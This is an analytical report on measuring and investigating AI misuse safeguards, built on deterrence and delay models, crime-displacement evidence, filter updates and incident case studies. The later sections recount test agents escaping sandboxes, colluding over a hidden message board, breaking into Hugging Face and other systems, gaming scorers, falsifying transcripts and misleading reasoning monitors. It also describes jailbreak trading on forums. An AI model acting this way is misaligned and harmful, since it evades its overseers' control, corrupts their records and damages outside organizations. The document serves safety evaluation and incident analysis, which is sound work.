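**Share of incidents prevented = 1 − (A with the safeguard / A without it) × (1 − e)**

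Deterrence raises this share from 50% to 67% when a filter's efficacy is 50%, but only from 98% to 98.7% when its efficacy is 98%. A mediocre filter that deters attackers can therefore be more useful than its test results suggest.

Deterrence can also make a filter look worse, because the people who give up are often the least skilled. In the earlier example of a filter that stops 99% of novices and 80% of experts, novices made 475 of the attempts that would succeed without the filter, and experts made 25. If deterrence prevents 200 of the novice attempts, incidents fall from about 10 to 8, but measured efficacy also falls, from 98.05% to 97.4%.

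### Safeguards as delays

Clymer and colleagues, in their safety case for an imaginary AI assistant, model a safeguard as something that uses up attackers' time. Their example is a novice trying to create a dangerous pathogen. The model needs these inputs:

1. Experts estimate a, the number of attempts per year, and D, the average damage per success.
2. They estimate how much time attackers will invest, since some would stop after a month and others would continue for a year.
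3. They estimate p_none(t), the chance that someone who invests time t succeeds with no AI assistant.
4. With the help of tests of the AI model's dangerous capabilities, they estimate p_open(t), the chance of success with an unprotected assistant, and Q, the number of harmful requests an attacker would make per week.
5. A red team measures E(r), the total extra time it takes to get r harmful requests past the safeguards.

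The delay determines p_safe(t), the chance of success with a protected assistant:

**p_safe(r / Q + E(r)) = p_open(r / Q)**

Someone who needs 60 answers and makes 10 requests a week would take 6 weeks with an unprotected assistant. If evading the safeguards adds 6 weeks in total, that person's chance of success after 12 weeks is the same as it would have been after 6 weeks without safeguards.

The risk in each situation is an average over attackers with different amounts of time. The paper writes it as an integral, which is equivalent to a sum over small steps of time:

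**Risk = a × D × sum of [share of attackers who invest time t × p(t)]**

**Uplift = risk with the protected assistant − risk with no assistant**

Uplift here is a difference in expected damage, not the ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues use. Some invented numbers show how the model works when safeguards double the time everything takes:

| Time invested | Attempts per year | Success with no AI | Success with unprotected AI | Success with protected AI |
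|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 500 | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| 12 weeks | 300 | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| 24 weeks | 200 | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Total successes per year | | 13 | 100 | 37 |

The unprotected assistant adds 87 successes a year and the protected one adds 24. Multiplying by D turns these into damage.

The paper's equation for the risk with no AI assistant contains p_open, which is almost certainly a misprint for p_none, the term the paper defines for this case. With the printed equation, the uplift in the example would be 37 − 100 = −63, which would mean that releasing the assistant prevented attacks. No delay could produce a positive uplift, because a delay can only lower the chance of success below p_open.

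Attackers' patience is part of the threat in this model. If 500 of the 1,000 attackers were willing to spend 24 weeks and only 200 stopped after 4, successes with the protected assistant would rise from 37 to 64, even though the safeguards would still double the time needed. An evaluator who checked only the number of attempts would see no change and might wrongly blame the filter for the rise.

The estimate of E(r) depends on how the red team works. Clymer and colleagues let its members answer the easiest requests first and use any jailbreak they can find or buy online, which makes the measured delay shorter than the one most novices would face. AISI notes that testing all safeguards at once is often impractical, so developers may have to measure them separately and combine the results. In the example, the developer estimates the time lost to account bans in a separate test, and experts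 adjust for illegal tricks that a red team can't try.

Clymer and colleagues also assume in their model that attackers make the same requests in the same order whether or not a filter interferes, and that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. They concede that some assumptions are false, but argue that developers can compensate by choosing cautious values.

### The delay before incidents rise

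Clymer and colleagues used the model to simulate a sudden collapse of the safeguards. In the simulation, novices begin their attempts at random times. On a chosen date, someone publishes a universal jailbreak, and the assistant becomes as helpful to attackers as an unprotected one. People partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue faster. Across many simulated runs, risk crossed the developer's threshold about three months after the jailbreak appeared.

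Clymer and colleagues chose the parameters behind the three-month figure for illustration and describe the exercise as a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, so the figure is not a forecast for any real system. They use it to argue that their hypothetical developer could safely take a month to repair its safeguards or restrict access, but they warn that a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

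The more general consequence is that incident counts lag behind a safeguard's failure whenever attacks take a long time. Suppose 100 attempts finish at the end of each month, after three months of work. With a working filter 2% succeed, and with no filter 20% would. The filter collapses on January 1, and each attempt's chance of success rises in proportion to the time it has spent unfiltered. Investigators discover every incident two months after it happens:

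| Month | Incidents that occur | Incidents discovered |
|---|---|---|
| December | 2 | 2 |
| January | 8 | 2 |
| February | 14 | 2 |
| March | 20 | 8 |
| April | 20 | 14 |
| May | 20 | 20 |

The filter fails overnight, but the number of discovered incidents stays flat for two months and then climbs until May. An evaluator could easily mistake that climb for a growing threat. Even if engineers repair the filter in February, incidents may continue into spring as people finish attempts with answers they already have.

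A developer can get an earlier warning by measuring the delay directly. AISI suggests continuous evaluation or a jailbreak bounty program, which pays people to report ways past the safeguards. If the time a red team needs to get 60 answers drops from 12 weeks to 6, the developer knows that evasion now takes almost no extra time, months before any attack succeeds. But the developer learns this only if the red team finds the jailbreak or hears about it.

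The lag would also be shorter if a published jailbreak attracted new attackers. The simulation leaves out this effect because it fixes the number of attempts per year.

### Evidence on deterrence and displacement

Criminologists have long studied what offenders do when the police or a property owner makes a crime harder to commit. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a manual for US police, lists five ways in which offenders may shift their activity, known as displacement. The opposite effect, "diffusion of benefits", occurs when crime also falls in places or at times that the measure did not cover.

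Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. The evaluators had looked for side effects 572 times. The last column below gives possible equivalents in AI misuse:

| What offenders change | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion found | Possible equivalent in AI misuse |
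|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% | Using another company's model |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% | Turning from malware to spam |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% | Choosing a victim with weaker defenses |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% | Disguising requests |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% | Waiting for a release with new, untested filters |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% | |

Guerette and Bowers conclude that displacement is the exception, and that when it occurs, it is smaller on average than the original reduction in crime. The Campbell Collaboration's *Hot spots policing is associated with reductions in crime* (2024) reviewed 65 studies, 27 of them randomized trials, and similarly found that concentrating police on high-crime places was more likely to reduce crime nearby than to push it there.

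These reviews are good evidence against the common belief that blocked offenders always go elsewhere, but weaker evidence about AI misuse. Only 49 of the 572 examinations concerned changes of method, the response most relevant to a filter, and in those displacement was more common than diffusion. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which makes the evaluations available, advises using the percentages only as a general guide because many of the studies had weak designs. Moving is also much easier online. Someone refused by one chatbot can open another in a minute, whereas a burglar has to get to know a new neighborhood.

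#### Police action against online attack services

A closer comparison is "booters", websites that flood a victim's internet connection with traffic for a few dollars. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found that attack traffic fell only temporarily after the FBI seized 15 booter sites in December 2018. One booter soon reopened at a new address.

Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, when they seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those in operation. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day, though with 80–90% fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, for about six weeks at most. When police seized 13 more addresses in May 2023, all the affected booters returned, typically within two days, and attacks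 hardly fell.

The effect of warnings lasted longer in one case. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that booter attacks were illegal. According to earlier research cited by Vu and colleagues, attacks on UK targets stopped growing during the campaign while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. The advertisements blocked nothing, so they could only have affected how many attacks people attempted.

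A temporary fall in attempts can mislead anyone who evaluates a new filter too early. Suppose a filter halves the leak rate and its launch also deters 30% of attempts for six weeks. Incidents fall from 40 a month to 14, then rise to 20 as attackers return. The filter is as effective as before, though the rise makes it seem weaker. An evaluator who used only the first six weeks would credit it with preventing 65% of incidents, when its lasting effect is 50%.

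#### What users of cybercrime forums say

The best direct evidence about AI misuse comes from Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*. They collected 97,895 threads about AI on cybercrime forums, posted between November 2022 and December 2025, and analyzed about 3,200 of them closely. Early on, users shared successful jailbreaks for the main chatbots. After late 2024, users became frustrated because working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week.

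The users responded in several ways that criminologists would predict. Many reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek had lighter guardrails than American models. Others turned to open models they could run on their own computers, where an old jailbreak keeps working because no company can update the model. Those models were slower and generally much less useful. Users also traded accounts and asked for help evading bans.

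Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails make large-scale misuse by novices harder. This conclusion is convincing for the people who use these forums, since bragging about a reliable jailbreak would bring them status and customers. The forums offer little evidence about state-backed hackers or others who don't discuss their work there. Even on the forums, the most successful users may have kept quiet.

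The evidence therefore contradicts a fixed number of attempts, but the error doesn't always go in the same direction. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 attackers in the earlier example leave because of the safeguards, and the mix of patience among those who remain is unchanged. Successes with the developer's own assistant fall from 37 to 26. What happens to the total depends on where the others go:

| What the 300 do | Their successes | Total successes |
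|---|---|---|
| Give up | 0 | 26 |
| Use tools without AI | 4 | 30 |
| Use an equally capable, unprotected AI | 30 | 56 |

In the last case, the developer's incident count falls by about 30% while total harm rises by half. If the alternative model is much weaker, as the open models on the forums were, the total would be closer to 30. A developer that assumes a fixed number of attempts therefore overstates its own product's risk when people give up, and may overlook the risk its safeguards shift to other products.

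### A filter that kept needing updates

Attackers who keep targeting a system may find new ways to disguise their attacks, so a filter can become less effective even if nobody changes it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening to a filter made by Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company. The filter screens requests to customers' AI systems and the systems' replies. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor identified 15 new threats that required an update. For 14 of them, an automated system wrote training examples and retrained the filter. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and handed it to human staff.

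The study examines six threats in detail. Three were new disguises for familiar harmful requests: classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical symbols. The other three were subjects on which Sangfor had not trained the filter: help with gambling and two kinds of misinformation. When a customer adds a subject such as gambling to what the filter must block, more attempts count as misuse, but the filter has not decayed.

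Ming and colleagues tested each version of the filter on the new threats and on six older public benchmarks. They scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when a filter either misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. Some of the results, with the six benchmarks averaged, were:

| Version | Older benchmarks | Classical Chinese | Gambling | Mathematical symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
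| Original, deployed March 30 | 85.3 | 72.7 | 52.4 | 58.0 |
| After the update for classical Chinese | 85.8 | 96.7 | 58.1 | 57.4 |
| After the update for gambling | 86.4 | 95.2 | 98.6 | 66.6 |
| After the update for mathematical symbols | 86.8 | 96.2 | 98.2 | 97.0 |

The original filter, unchanged, did much worse on the new threats than on the older benchmarks. Each update then fixed the filter's weakness against the threat it targeted. Its average score on the older benchmarks fell only once, by 0.6 points after the update for one kind of misinformation, and ended higher than it began.

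F1 can't be converted into a leak rate, but the study gives detection rates for two of the threats. The original filter caught 42.6% of gambling requests, and the updated one caught 98.9%. For role-play, detection hardly changed, from 97.4% to 97.7%. The original filter's fault was blocking 67% of harmless role-play requests, which the update cut to 1.7%. A low F1 score for a new kind of request therefore doesn't prove that attackers were getting through.

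A small share of unfamiliar attempts can lower a filter's overall efficacy, just as a small share of experts can. If a filter stops 98% of familiar attempts but only 43% of a new kind, and the new kind makes up 5% of all attempts, the share of attempts that get through rises from 2% to 4.8%.

This is a vendor's account of its own product. The six threats came from traffic that had already slipped past the filter, so the scores reflect the filter's known gaps, not its average performance. The count of 15 threats in a few months also does not prove that attacks were accelerating. Sangfor's staff could previously handle only three or four a month, and the new system also searches traffic for unfamiliar subjects, so the company may have just found and fixed more. The evidence of decay is more credible because the original filter also scored only 71–82 on test sets built from three published attack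 methods. Sangfor has released its nine new test sets, so others can check the results.

The company says an update takes 16–24 hours, compared with 40–90 hours of manual work before. The 16–24 hours begin only when staff confirm a threat, and attackers may have been using it for weeks by then.

### Retesting with frozen versions

An evaluator can separate a weakened filter from changed attacks by keeping an exact copy of the filter as launched, together with a sample of the attacks from that time. When incidents rise, the evaluator collects a new sample and runs both sets against both versions. For the developer with 40 incidents instead of 10, the possible leak rates include:

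| Launch filter, old attacks | Launch filter, new attacks | Current filter, old attacks | Current filter, new attacks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 8% | 8% | An update weakened the filter |
| 2% | 8% | 2% | 8% | Attackers changed their methods |
| 2% | 4% | 4% | 8% | Some of each |
| 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | More attempts, or attempts likelier to succeed with no filter |

When attackers change their methods, a filter can stop meeting its rating. This doesn't clearly count as either a "failed safeguard" or a "larger threat", because the filter underperforms but the attackers caused it. The remedy is to train the filter on new data, and undoing its latest update would not help.

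The samples must include both failed and successful attacks. If the evaluator collects only attacks that got past the current filter, the filter's leak rate on them will be 100% however well it works. The filter's own log overrepresents the attacks it blocked, so the evaluator should also draw on victims' reports and random audits.

Even a representative sample can favor the launch filter. Attackers revise their requests until they pass the filter in use, so new attacks exploit the current version's weaknesses. An older, generally worse version may catch some of them by luck, which would make a good update look like a mistake. To check for this, the developer can give equally skilled red teams the same number of hours to attack each version from scratch.

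Keeping the launch version for comparison also reveals gradual losses. Sangfor deploys an update only if the score on each earlier threat falls by no more than 5 points from the previous version. Four updates could each lower the filter's score on a threat by 4 points and pass, but comparing the filter with the launch version would show the full 16-point loss.

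## Investigating a single incident

Retesting old and new versions of a filter requires a sample of attacks, but some of the most serious incidents happen only once. An investigator then has no incident rate to compare with a forecast, but usually has a record of what each safeguard did, which alerts it raised and how staff responded. The investigator can often use that record to work out where protection failed, but not how often it would fail again.

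### Six questions in order

The investigator can ask the same six questions about every safeguard that might have stopped the harm:

| Question | Where the error probably lies if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| 1. Was the safeguard running? | The safeguard, if someone disabled it by mistake. If the company left it off on purpose, possibly the assumption that other protections were enough |
| 2. Did it cover this kind of action? | The threat assumption, if nobody had thought of the action. The safeguard, if the company had promised to cover it |
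| 3. Did it detect the action? | The safeguard |
| 4. Did anyone act on the alert? | The safeguard, if staff overlooked the alert. Both, if they read it and underestimated the danger |
| 5. Would correct operation have prevented the harm? | The threat assumption, because the safeguard was too weak even when it worked as intended |
| 6. Did its designers intend it to handle such an event? | The threat assumption. If the answer is yes, the safeguard |

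An investigation should first establish whether the filter was running, because a filter that was off can't have missed anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes filters that were off from May 2025 to April 2026. If a contractor had obtained dangerous instructions in one of those chats, the incident would have been evidence of poor deployment, but not of how well the filters recognize dangerous requests.

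The questions also show why a monitor can test well and still protect poorly. Suppose a monitor runs on 95% of a company's systems and recognizes 90% of the dangerous actions there. Staff act properly on 80% of its alerts, and 90% of those responses come in time. The company then stops 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 62% of dangerous actions, although a test of the monitor alone would give 90%. Raising the monitor's detection rate to 99% would bring the total to 68%, while getting staff to act properly on 95% of alerts would bring it to 73%.

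### How often a protection is needed, and how often it fails

Engineers who design emergency systems, such as the automatic shutdown in a chemical plant, separate two quantities that a single accident combines. A "demand" is an occasion when the plant needs the protection, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that the protection doesn't work on such an occasion:

**Accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand**

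In the basic formula, A × q is the number of demands, and the leak rate, 1 − e, is the probability of failure.

If a plant expects 4 demands a year on its protection system and rates the system at a 1% chance of failure per demand, it should have one accident every 25 years on average. Suppose an accident happens in the first year. If the logs show 100 demands that year, one failure is what the rating predicts, and the plant underestimated the threat. If they show 4 demands, the chance of any failure at the rated reliability was only 4%, so the rating is suspect. Investigators of a single AI incident should therefore look for every earlier occasion when the safeguard was needed, including those when it worked.

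A safeguard can also break long before anyone needs it. If it fails silently about once in ten years and engineers test it once a year, each fault lasts six months on average, so the probability of failure on demand is about 5%. Monthly tests would reduce this to 0.4%. Accidentally switching off an AI filter creates the same kind of hidden fault.

#### Learning from near misses

Nuclear accidents are rare, so nuclear engineers study precursors, events that could have led to an accident if more had gone wrong. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The reactor was at low power, and operators isolated the valve in about 20 minutes. In March 1979, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where operators had not received the lessons from Davis-Besse. That reactor was near full power, the operators took more than two hours to isolate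 the valve, and part of the core melted.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now analyzes precursors systematically. For each one, its analysts estimate the chance that it would have led to core damage, given which equipment had failed and which protections remained.

Suppose an AI company's agents escape their sandboxes 30 times a year, and the two remaining protections have failure probabilities of 10% and 20%. If their failures are unrelated, each escape has a 2% chance of causing serious harm, and the company should expect 0.6 serious accidents a year. It would still have a 55% chance of a year without one, and might then wrongly conclude that its safeguards were adequate. The danger is greater if the two protections tend to fail together, as layered filters often do.

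### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had several precursors. In its technical report, OpenAI describes how agents in training and testing exploited a shared service that supplied them with software packages:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the package service | A team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
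| June 26–27 | Gained administrator control of the service | After an alert, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded the service until it failed | After a second alert, staff discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and closed the known routes |
| July 7–8 | Found a new route to the internet | Resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
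| July 19–20 | Took control of more of OpenAI's research systems | After a third alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

#### The filters were off

OpenAI ran the tests without its misuse filters, its production instructions or the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions, so the break-in is not evidence that those safeguards work badly. When OpenAI later ran the reviewer on a set of records from the incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

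With the filters off, isolation, monitoring and the response team had to provide all the protection.

#### The isolation failed

The isolation was running and was meant to prevent unauthorized connections of this kind, so under the sixth question this counts as a failed safeguard. The agents got past it by exploiting previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says it had balanced security against usefulness based on its "understanding of the threat at the time", which suggests that it also underestimated the threat.

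The repair in early July is a clearer case of a wrong threat assumption. On July 6, agents tried to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service and failed. By July 8, they had found another way out. The repair seems to have closed the routes it targeted, but that was not enough against agents that could find new ones.

#### Staff saw the warnings

The June alert worked, and responders traced the activity to agents that were using the package service as a message board and to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the decision to let the test continue. Since staff had already identified the source of the alert, this decision was a misjudgment of the danger, which was partly a failure of the safeguard and partly a mistaken assumption about the threat.

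The June responders had found the message board, but OpenAI says its leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about it in early July, when they were deciding how to repair the service. If they had known, they might have kept the tests paused for longer.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but it is easier to recognize an attack after studying it, and an alert alone would not have been enough. The more important change may be a new rule that staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so this rule would have required them to pause the test.

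#### The agents cooperated

The best account of the agents' behavior is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it.

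Cooperation let the agents do things that a single agent probably could not have done. Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances on the test so that others could learn from the results. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined it. Multiplying the number of agents by each one's separate chance of misbehaving would not have predicted this, because one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did.

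The test itself increased the threat to the isolation. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal tests, and some of these were probably impossible. This group accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a task in it was about 47 times as likely to come up as one outside it. OpenAI could have reduced the threat by removing impossible tasks, without strengthening any safeguard.

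Failing to anticipate cooperation on this scale was an error in the threat assumption, at least in early May, when the company did not know enough about the threat. By July 7, some staff had seen agents exchange messages, reach the internet and take over a shared service, so the company was also failing to use what they knew.

#### Limits of the evidence

METR agreed with OpenAI not to assess how well the safeguards worked or how well the company investigated. The answers about filters, isolation and alerts therefore come mainly from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people interpret them. However, METR thinks the cybersecurity filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

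The records were not fully reliable. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but more skillful falsification would be harder to find. METR also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Investigators of future incidents will need records that the agents under investigation can't alter.

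### Anthropic's incidents and dismissed warnings

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left it available.

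Here the isolation was not running, so the answer to the first question is no. The usual misuse filters were off too, as in OpenAI's tests. The answer to the third question is also no, since neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had noticed the activity. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar points out that the earliest of these incidents went undetected for about three months. It adds that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

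A month after the first report, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defense. The company had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests. Testing partners must now verify the isolation before every evaluation, which shortens the time a hidden fault can last.

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure in the same August post. It uses automated monitors to find flawed training environments, such as tasks that a model can pass by cheating. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. These warnings were not directly about the break-ins, but Anthropic suspects that flaws in training contributed to the models' behavior.

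At both companies, automated detection worked but people made the wrong decision, and the remedies differ. OpenAI's on-call staff accepted that the June activity was real but misjudged how serious it was, so they needed clearer rules about when to stop a test. Anthropic's reviewers wrongly decided there was no problem, so the company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning.

A heavier workload can make such errors more likely. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than its systems could vet them. Suppose reviewers can check 100 warnings a week properly and dismiss the rest. They miss nothing when 80 arrive and miss half when 200 arrive, even though the monitor and reviewers are as capable as before. The engineers' formula treats the number of demands and the probability of failure as separate, but when a safeguard depends on people, more demands can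 raise the probability of failure. An investigator may therefore find that the safeguard got worse because the threat got larger.

### Replaying an incident to estimate a rate

Anthropic's explanation of the break-ins changed as it investigated. In July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. It based this view on the models' written reasoning, which often described the real internet as a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the behavior partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, but still says that proper isolation would have prevented the break-ins.

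The researchers reached this conclusion by restarting the models from particular points in the original transcripts and changing the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, Claude Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped its attack during the original incident but continued in most of the reruns, so its original restraint may have been luck.

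Reruns let investigators estimate a rate from a single event. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. If we treat the model's own restraint as a safeguard, these rates estimate its probability of failure on demand. They don't show how often such situations arise. They also may not apply to real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

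Researchers can also use old transcripts to answer the fifth question, whether a working safeguard would have prevented the harm. Anthropic tested several safeguards on the three incidents it had studied in depth:

| Safeguard | Would have caught or blocked |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filters | All three |
| Classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in Anthropic's coding product | Two |
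| New monitors that review the model's written reasoning afterwards | Two |

The last type of monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written claims that its targets weren't real. OpenAI also relies on monitoring written reasoning, so this is a reason to be cautious about its claim that such monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face attack. Replays, like shadow mode, can't show what a model would have tried next if a filter had blocked it.

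### Whether the company should have foreseen the threat

A company may still be at fault when its safeguard worked as designed but the threat was larger than it had assumed, because the assumption may have been unreasonable. California made this argument when it sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that in the preceding weeks the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

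The state has yet to prove these claims. It is suing under unfair business practice and public nuisance laws, and it also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety measures. A company spokesperson quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) replied that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The reply may be a fair complaint about unequal treatment, but it weakens any claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

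Much depends on how precisely the company had to foresee the event. OpenAI's tests measured whether models could find and exploit software flaws, so the company could have predicted that they might find one in the test environment, though it could hardly have predicted which unknown flaw they would exploit. In ordinary negligence cases, US courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the general kind of harm, not exactly how it came about.

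An investigator should also judge foreseeability by what the company knew when it made each decision. The case against OpenAI is much stronger for its decision to resume testing on July 7 than for its original isolation design. OpenAI accepts, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Undisclosed near misses make this judgment harder for outsiders. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures use the same definition, an estimate of demands on OpenAI's safeguards based on public reports would have been too low by a factor of about three.

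### What incident reports must say about causes

Incident reports under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must include most of the information needed to answer the six questions. Developers that sign the code agree to send the EU's AI Office reports of serious incidents, with the chain of events and a root cause analysis that covers the model's output, the factors that contributed to it, and any failures or circumventions of safeguards. They also report related patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

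The code's list does not specifically include the threat the safeguard was designed to withstand, but signatories must separately give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before release. Officials could compare the two documents to check whether the incident exceeded the developer's stated assumptions.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires much less. A developer normally has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. As enacted, the law requires the report to include the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer could comply without saying whether a safeguard was running or staff had ignored an alert.

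The law's definition also leaves out many precursors. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, which would exclude the attack on Hugging Face. Another category covers models that get around their developer's controls by deceiving the developer, but only outside tests designed to elicit that behavior and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over whether the agents' falsified transcripts meet that standard.

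The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies systematically log agents' misbehavior and investigate the most serious cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers. The investigators would look for the motives behind the behavior and how training and deployment produced them. To tell a failed safeguard from a larger threat, they would also need to examine the safeguards and the company's response, which METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded.

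## Weighing the evidence for each explanation

An evaluator often ends up with several pieces of evidence that differ in strength and point in different directions. For example, a retest may suggest that the filter has weakened while an audit suggests that attempts have risen. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how to combine them. The evaluator starts with the odds of one explanation against another and updates them with each new piece of evidence:

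**Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Forensic experts use it to explain the strength of evidence such as a DNA match (Fenton and Neil, 2021, *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence*). A ratio of 10 multiplies the first explanation's odds by 10, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of 75%.

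In the running example, the 40 incidents could come from a fall in efficacy from 98% to 92% or from a quadrupling of attempts. If incidents are independent, the chance of exactly 40 is about 6.3% under either explanation, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An evaluator who thought the two explanations equally likely before seeing the count should still think so afterwards.

### Retesting the filter

Suppose testers now run 100 independent attacks on the filter. All of the attacks would succeed with no filter, and the mix of attackers matches the real one. Each attack has a 2% chance of success if efficacy is still 98%, and an 8% chance if it has fallen to 92%. For k successes, the ratio in favor of a weakened filter is:

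**Likelihood ratio = (0.08 / 0.02)^k × (0.92 / 0.98)^(100 − k)**

Each success multiplies the odds of a weakened filter by 4, and each failed attack lowers them by about 6%.

| Successes in 100 attacks | Probability if the filter weakened | Probability if the threat grew | What the result favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9% | 27.3% | Larger threat, by about 30 to 1 |
| 4 | 5.4% | 9.0% | Larger threat, by 1.7 to 1 |
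| 5 | 9.0% | 3.5% | Weakened filter, by 2.5 to 1 |
| 8 | 14.6% | 0.074% | Weakened filter, by about 196 to 1 |

If the two explanations start out equally likely, 8 successes make a weakened filter 99.5% likely, and 2 successes make a larger threat 97% likely. A result of 4 or 5 successes does little to distinguish them, so the testers would need to run more attacks.

Eight successful attacks are evidence that the safeguard's efficacy against current attackers has fallen, but they don't establish why. To find the cause, the testers would still need to retest the launch version.

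### Doubt about the attacker mix

The testers may also have misjudged the mix of attackers. In the earlier example, a filter stopped 99% of novices and 80% of experts. If experts made 37 of the 100 test attacks, about 8 attacks would succeed even if the filter had not changed.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to allow for a flaw in the reasoning behind an estimate. Suppose the estimated chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. That figure applies only if the argument behind it is sound. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall chance is about one in a million.

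The same averaging works for a test result. Say there is a 20% chance that the testers got the mix wrong, and that any number of successes from 0 to 19 would then be equally likely, whichever explanation is true. The probability of 8 successes is 0.8 × 14.6% + 0.2 × 5% = 12.6% if the filter weakened, and 0.8 × 0.074% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.06% if the threat grew. The ratio falls from 196 to 12:

| Chance that the mix was wrong | 8 successes favor a weakened filter by | 2 successes favor a larger threat by |
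|---|---|---|
| 0% | 196 to 1 | 30 to 1 |
| 5% | 44 to 1 | 24 to 1 |
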